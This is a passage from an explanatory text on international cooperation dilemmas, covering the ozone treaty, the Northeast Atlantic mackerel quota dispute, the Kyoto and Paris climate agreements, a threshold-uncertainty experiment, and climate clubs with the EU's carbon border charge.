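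The ban was not enough to bring in poorer countries, which were only beginning to buy refrigerators in large numbers. In the example, a country that has to pay 5 to give up CFCs gets 8.6 by joining nine others and 9 by staying out. A payment of 0.5 would persuade it to join, and the other nine would gain 12.6 between them. In 1990 the members set up a fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs of complying. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

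Others think the problem was easy to solve. By the late 1980s chemical companies expected to be able to sell substitutes, and the benefits of ending CFC use were very large. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein noted in 2007 that the American government had estimated the original treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $3.5 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancers. The estimated benefit was still about $1.4 trillion if no other country cut its CFCs. On those figures, cooperating was the dominant action for the United States, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found in 1997 that many countries had made larger early cuts than the treaty required, and concluded that it may have been mostly symbolic.

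This explains why the rich countries went first, but not why everyone followed. Consider a country with a hundredth of America's population and a hundredth of its CFC use. Its own cuts do a hundredth as much for the ozone layer, and it has a hundredth as many citizens to benefit, so the cuts are worth about $140 million to it, even if it values a life as highly as the United States does. They cost it about $210 million. Even with cheap substitutes, such a country would gain by leaving the cuts to others, and most countries are small. The treaty also increased demand for substitutes, and companies invested in them once they knew that governments would restrict CFCs. It is hard to measure how much the trade limits contributed, because if the threat of them persuaded countries to join, they did not have to be imposed.

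The treaty has also survived cheating, and no country broke off cooperation in response. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government inspected factories, and emissions fell back within about two years.

### Mackerel in the Northeast Atlantic

Six parties with coasts on the Northeast Atlantic share a large stock of mackerel: the European Union, the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland, Greenland and the Faroe Islands. Russia also fishes it, mostly in international waters. Every autumn the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), a scientific body that advises governments, recommends a maximum catch for the following year, and the coastal states meet to discuss it. These figures, in thousands of tonnes, come mainly from ICES's *Mackerel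 (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025):

| Year | Advised catch | Sum of declared quotas | Actual catch | Catch above advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 527–572 | 885 | 877 | 53% |
| 2011 | 529–672 | 959 | 950 | 41% |
| 2012 | 586–639 | 927 | 900 | 41% |
| 2013 | 497–542 | 906 | 937 | 73% |
| 2014 | 927–1,011 | 1,392 | 1,402 | 39% |
| 2015 | 831–906 | 1,229 | 1,216 | 34% |
| 2016 | 774 | 1,057 | 1,100 | 42% |
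| 2017 | 857 | 1,173 | 1,161 | 35% |
| 2018 | 551 | 998 | 1,024 | 86% |
| 2019 | 770 | 864 | 838 | 9% |
| 2020 | 922 | 1,091 | 1,032 | 12% |
| 2021 | 852 | 1,199 | 1,083 | 27% |
| 2022 | 795 | 1,188 | 1,047 | 32% |
| 2023 | 782 | 1,188 | 1,057 | 35% |
| 2024 | 739 | 991 | 898 | 21% |
| 2025 | 577 | 761 | 755 (expected) | 31% |
| 2026 | 174 | – | about 400 (expected) | about 130% |

Where ICES gave a range, the last column compares the catch with the upper end.

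On the whole, the fleets kept to their quotas. From 2010 to 2024 they caught 15.5 million tonnes, against declared quotas of 16.0 million. Catches exceeded quotas in four of the fifteen years, never by more than about 4 per cent. Cheating seems to have been a problem earlier, since ICES suspects considerable underreporting before 2000. But in the years in the table, governments authorised the overfishing openly.

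The coastal states agreed on how much mackerel could be caught. According to the 2024 edition of the Scottish Government's *Management of shared fish stocks*, the delegations set that year's total at 739,386 tonnes, the amount ICES had advised, but regretted that they had not agreed on measures to manage the stock. Baird Maritime's *North-East Atlantic coastal states reach agreement on mackerel, blue whiting and herring* reported that all six accepted the advised figure of 576,958 tonnes for 2025. Each state then set its own quota based on what it considered its fair share, and the quotas came to 760,714 tonnes, partly because states may carry unused quota over from one year to the next.

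### Why they could not agree on shares

In 2005 Iceland caught 363 tonnes of mackerel. The fish then spread north-west into its waters, and in 2008 Iceland caught 112,286 tonnes. Greenland's catch rose from 62 tonnes in 2011 to 78,581 in 2014. States that had fished mackerel for decades wanted shares based on past catches, while the newcomers wanted them based on where the fish now were.

In 2014 the EU, Norway and the Faroe Islands agreed on shares among themselves and set aside part of the total for everyone else. Iceland, which was not included, set its own limit of 147,547 tonnes (IceNews, *Iceland sets mackerel quota*, 2014). That year's declared quotas were the highest in the table. After the agreement expired at the end of 2020, Norway's catch rose from 211,672 tonnes in 2020 to 294,086 in 2022, and the Faroese catch from 69,064 tonnes in 2020 to 175,832 in 2023, although the advised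 total was falling.

A state that expects negotiators to consider past catches when they divide the fish has good reason to fish heavily during the talks, because holding back would permanently give the others a larger share. The Californian water users likewise pumped as much as they could to establish a claim.

Repeated meetings did not solve this. Under the folk theorem, many agreements are possible between states that will fish the same stock for decades, but each agreement divides the fish differently, and each state prefers a different one. The political scientist James Fearon pointed out in 1998 that a long future makes an agreement easier to enforce but harder to reach. Suppose a state loses 10 by holding out for a year and, if it wins, gets an extra 2 every year afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.75, the extra catch is worth at most 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8, so the state settles at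 once. With a discount factor of 0.95, the extra catch is worth 40, so the state will hold out if it thinks its chance of winning is more than one in four.

The mackerel talks failed mainly because the states could not agree on shares, rather than because they broke agreements. The temptation to take too much was still the underlying cause, but it affected governments when they set their quotas, before there was any agreement to break.

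### The collapse in the advice, and the deal of four

In September 2025, ICES estimated that the mackerel spawning stock had fallen to 2.74 million tonnes. That is below the lower limit of 3.07 million, the smallest stock from which mackerel have been known to reproduce well. ICES cut its advised catch by 70 per cent, to 174,357 tonnes for 2026.

The six could no longer agree even on a total catch. In December 2025 the UK, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands made their own agreement, reproduced in the 2026 edition of the Scottish Government's *Management of shared fish stocks*. They set the total at 299,010 tonnes, 71 per cent above the scientific advice, and allocated themselves 79.45 per cent of it. The agreement runs to the end of 2028 and continues after that, but a party can then leave with a year's notice.

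The four took their figure of 299,010 tonnes from ICES, which had calculated it as the catch its usual rule would allow without the further cut for a stock below the limit. ICES put the chance that the stock would still be below the limit in 2027 at 57 per cent with this catch, compared with 50 per cent under its advice and 79 per cent if catches stayed as high as in 2025.

The EU objected. According to the European Commission's *Fisheries ministers agree fishing opportunities 2026* (2025), no total had been set for mackerel, and the EU based its provisional quota for the first half of the year on the scientific advice. World Fishing reported complaints from the European industry that the four had left too little for the EU. In March 2026 the EU raised its quota. An Irish skipper told RTÉ (2026) that his boat had fished for only 14 days and would have stayed in port until 2027 without the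 increase.

Partial agreements have still reduced the excess. According to a summary of the deal in World Fishing, the coastal states' combined fishing comes to about 107.5 per cent of the total, compared with almost 118 per cent without the deal. Russia set itself a further 67,548 tonnes, about 22.5 per cent of the total. The coastal states' and Russia's shares add up to about 389,000 tonnes, close to the 400,000 that Norwegian scientists expect the fleets to catch in 2026.

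In August 2026 the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, which regulates fishing in international waters there, adopted measures similar to Montreal's trade limits. It capped Russia's mackerel catch in those waters at 1,495 tonnes. According to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026), ships from other member countries may not refuel vessels carrying Russian mackerel caught above the cap or take the fish on board. This makes fishing outside the rules more expensive for Russia, but it does not settle the shares of the other six.

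The stock has recovered slightly. ICES now estimates it at 3.2 million tonnes and on 30 September 2026 advised a catch of 352,938 tonnes for 2027, twice as much as the year before. The Norwegian scientist responsible for the stock, Are Salthaug, attributes the recovery to a good number of young fish and to countries roughly halving their catch in 2026. In Havforskningsinstituttet's *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026), he also warns that even if everyone follows the advice, there is a 33 per cent risk that the stock will be below the limit in 2028.

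Ian Gatt, who speaks for Scotland's mackerel industry, thinks the recovery vindicates the four governments. He told Strong (2026, *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*) that a sharing agreement among all the coastal states was still essential. In October, European supermarkets were pressing the industry for a long-term solution (Sturgeon, 2026, *Retailers Warn Europe’s Fishing Industry to Stop Overfishing*). The states began that autumn's talks with a larger stock but still disagreed over how to divide it.

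### Kyoto and Paris

Like CFCs, carbon dioxide affects everyone whichever country emits it, but countries emit it in producing almost everything they make. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrial countries accepted binding limits on their greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012. The limits averaged about 5 per cent below 1990 levels. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and developing countries had no limits.

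A country that missed its target was supposed to make up 1.3 times the shortfall in the next period. If it emitted 100 million tonnes too much, it would have to cut an extra 130 million tonnes later. But each government negotiated its own target for the next period, so it could ask for one 130 million tonnes looser or refuse to take one. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced in December 2011 that it was leaving, and faced no penalty. Japan and Russia stayed in the treaty but took no targets for the second period.

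The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped binding limits. The members share the goal of keeping warming well below 2 °C and trying to limit it to 1.5 °C. Each country decides for itself what to pledge, reports on its progress and makes a new pledge every five years. The committee that oversees compliance can advise a country but not punish it. Nearly every country joined. In late 2025 the United Nations Environment Programme estimated that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5 °C if countries kept their pledges, and by about 2.8 °C under the policies then in place. The United States left the agreement for the second time in January 2026.

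The stable-coalition model predicts this combination of wide membership and modest cuts. However, the countries have at least agreed on the danger, and one might expect a shared danger to focus their attention.

### A catastrophe as an enforcer

According to Barrett's theory in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, if all countries knew exactly how much they could emit before disaster struck, fear of the disaster might be enough to make them keep to a treaty.

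Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with 400 students in Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and contribute them to the group. The chips stood for cuts in emissions. Each contributed chip earned every member €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, everyone lost €15. Before choosing, each student proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, neither of which was binding.

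Without the €15 loss, this is a prisoner's dilemma, because a cheap chip costs a player €0.10 and earns him €0.05, but earns the group €0.50. If everyone else contributes 15 chips, a player who does the same spends €1 on cheap chips and €5 on expensive ones. Contributing nothing would save him €6 but lose him €0.75 from the missing chips and €15 from the catastrophe, so he contributes. If nobody else contributes, he cannot reach 150 chips alone, so he contributes nothing either. The game therefore has two symmetrical equilibria. In one, everyone contributes 15 chips and gains €1.50 overall, and in the other, nobody contributes and everyone loses €15.

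In another version, the experimenters set the threshold only after everyone had contributed, by spinning a wheel that could land anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. Each chip in that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. Together with the usual €0.05, an expensive chip returns €0.20 to the player who paid €1 for it, so no selfish player will contribute one. The same chip returns €2 to the group as a whole, so the group does best to contribute all 200 chips. Without expensive chips, the group cannot contribute more than 100, and catastrophe is certain at 100 or below, so cheap chips are not worth contributing either. The only equilibrium is for everyone to contribute nothing.

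The experimenters also varied whether the loss was exactly €15 or somewhere between €10 and €20, which should make no difference because the average loss is the same.

| What was uncertain | Average proposed target | Average total pledged | Average total contributed | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
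| Threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Each of the two failures in the first row happened because one student contributed far less than pledged. When the threshold was known, 98 per cent of students contributed at least as much as they had pledged. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82 per cent contributed less than they had pledged. These groups proposed and pledged more than the other groups and then gave about half as much.

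The students in all four versions could send the same messages. Groups that knew the threshold had two equilibria, as in the stag hunt, and pledges could steer them to the better one. Groups that did not know the threshold had only one equilibrium, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and their members saw their proposals mainly as a way to encourage others to contribute.

The students did not behave exactly as selfish players would. With an uncertain threshold, only about three in ten contributed nothing, and slightly more contributed exactly their ten cheap chips. A later article, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, notes that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold.

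Cooperation is possible even if some uncertainty remains. With the payoffs in the experiment, the last expensive chip pays for itself if the threshold is known to within a range of 15 chips, because it lowers the chance of losing €15 by a fifteenth, which is worth €1. With a range of 16 it no longer does. Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* reports a follow-up experiment in which behaviour changed sharply around such a dividing line.

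Scientists know the climate's threshold far less precisely. Barrett and Dannenberg cite one influential estimate that the critical concentration of carbon dioxide for the large polar ice sheets lies between 350 and 550 parts per million. They argued in 2012 that countries would agree on a goal, pledge less than the goal required, and then do less than they had pledged. The estimates for Paris follow that pattern. The experiment cannot prove that an uncertain threshold is the reason, since its players were identical, decided only once and had no voters to answer to. A known threshold would also help less if countries disagreed about who should make the cuts. The students each had an obvious fair share of 15 chips, but the mackerel states and the climate negotiators have no such obvious share.

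### Climate clubs and border charges

Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that negotiators should look for other ways to turn the dilemma into a coordination game, such as Montreal's trade limits. The economist William Nordhaus proposed one in 2015 in *Climate Clubs*. Each member would keep its carbon price, the cost to a polluter of emitting a ton of carbon dioxide, at or above an agreed level. Members would also charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members.

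Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions, which makes 32,768 possible coalitions, and used a computer model to search for stable ones. Without a tariff on non-members, no ambitious coalition was stable. With target carbon prices up to about $50 a ton, tariffs of a few per cent were enough to bring in most or all of the regions. At $100 a ton, many regions stayed out even with a tariff of 10 per cent, because joining cost them more than the tariff did.

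Unlike most punishments, a small tariff often benefits a large importer that charges it, because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep their customers. The members would therefore want to carry out the threat. But Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, and proposed changing trade law to forbid retaliation. If they did retaliate, the tariff would hurt the members too.

No group of countries has adopted his plan. Germany promoted a Climate Club that opened in 2023 with 36 members, but they have no common carbon price and charge outsiders no tariff. In November 2025 the EU, China, Brazil and several other countries agreed to work together on their carbon markets, again without penalties for staying out.

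The EU's border charge on carbon, which began to apply on 1 January 2026, is the nearest thing to Nordhaus's tariff. It covers imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must buy certificates for the emissions involved in making these goods, at a price tied to what European producers pay. The EU is phasing in the full charge by 2034, and sales of certificates for 2026 are due to start in February 2027. Britain plans a similar charge from January 2027.

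The EU designed the charge to protect its producers from competitors who pay nothing for their emissions. It puts less pressure on outsiders than a club tariff would. Suppose a country sells the EU goods worth 100, of which 5 are steel and cement. A 20 per cent charge on the steel and cement comes to 1, while a 3 per cent tariff on everything comes to 3. The country can also reduce the charge by sending its cleanest steel to Europe and selling the rest elsewhere.

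The EU's carbon charge on imports does give other governments one reason to price carbon themselves. Importers can deduct any carbon price already paid in the country of origin, so a government that taxes its own steelmakers' emissions keeps money that would otherwise go to the EU. Goods from Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland are exempt because those countries take part in the EU's carbon market or have linked their own to it. In 2025 Turkey passed a law to set up a carbon market, partly because of the charge.

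Large outsiders have more ways to resist. Russia has challenged the charge at the World Trade Organization, and India and China have objected to it. The United States complained about its effect on American firms, and in August 2025 the European Commission promised to work on extra flexibility in applying the charge, as part of a trade deal that the EU made to limit new American tariffs.
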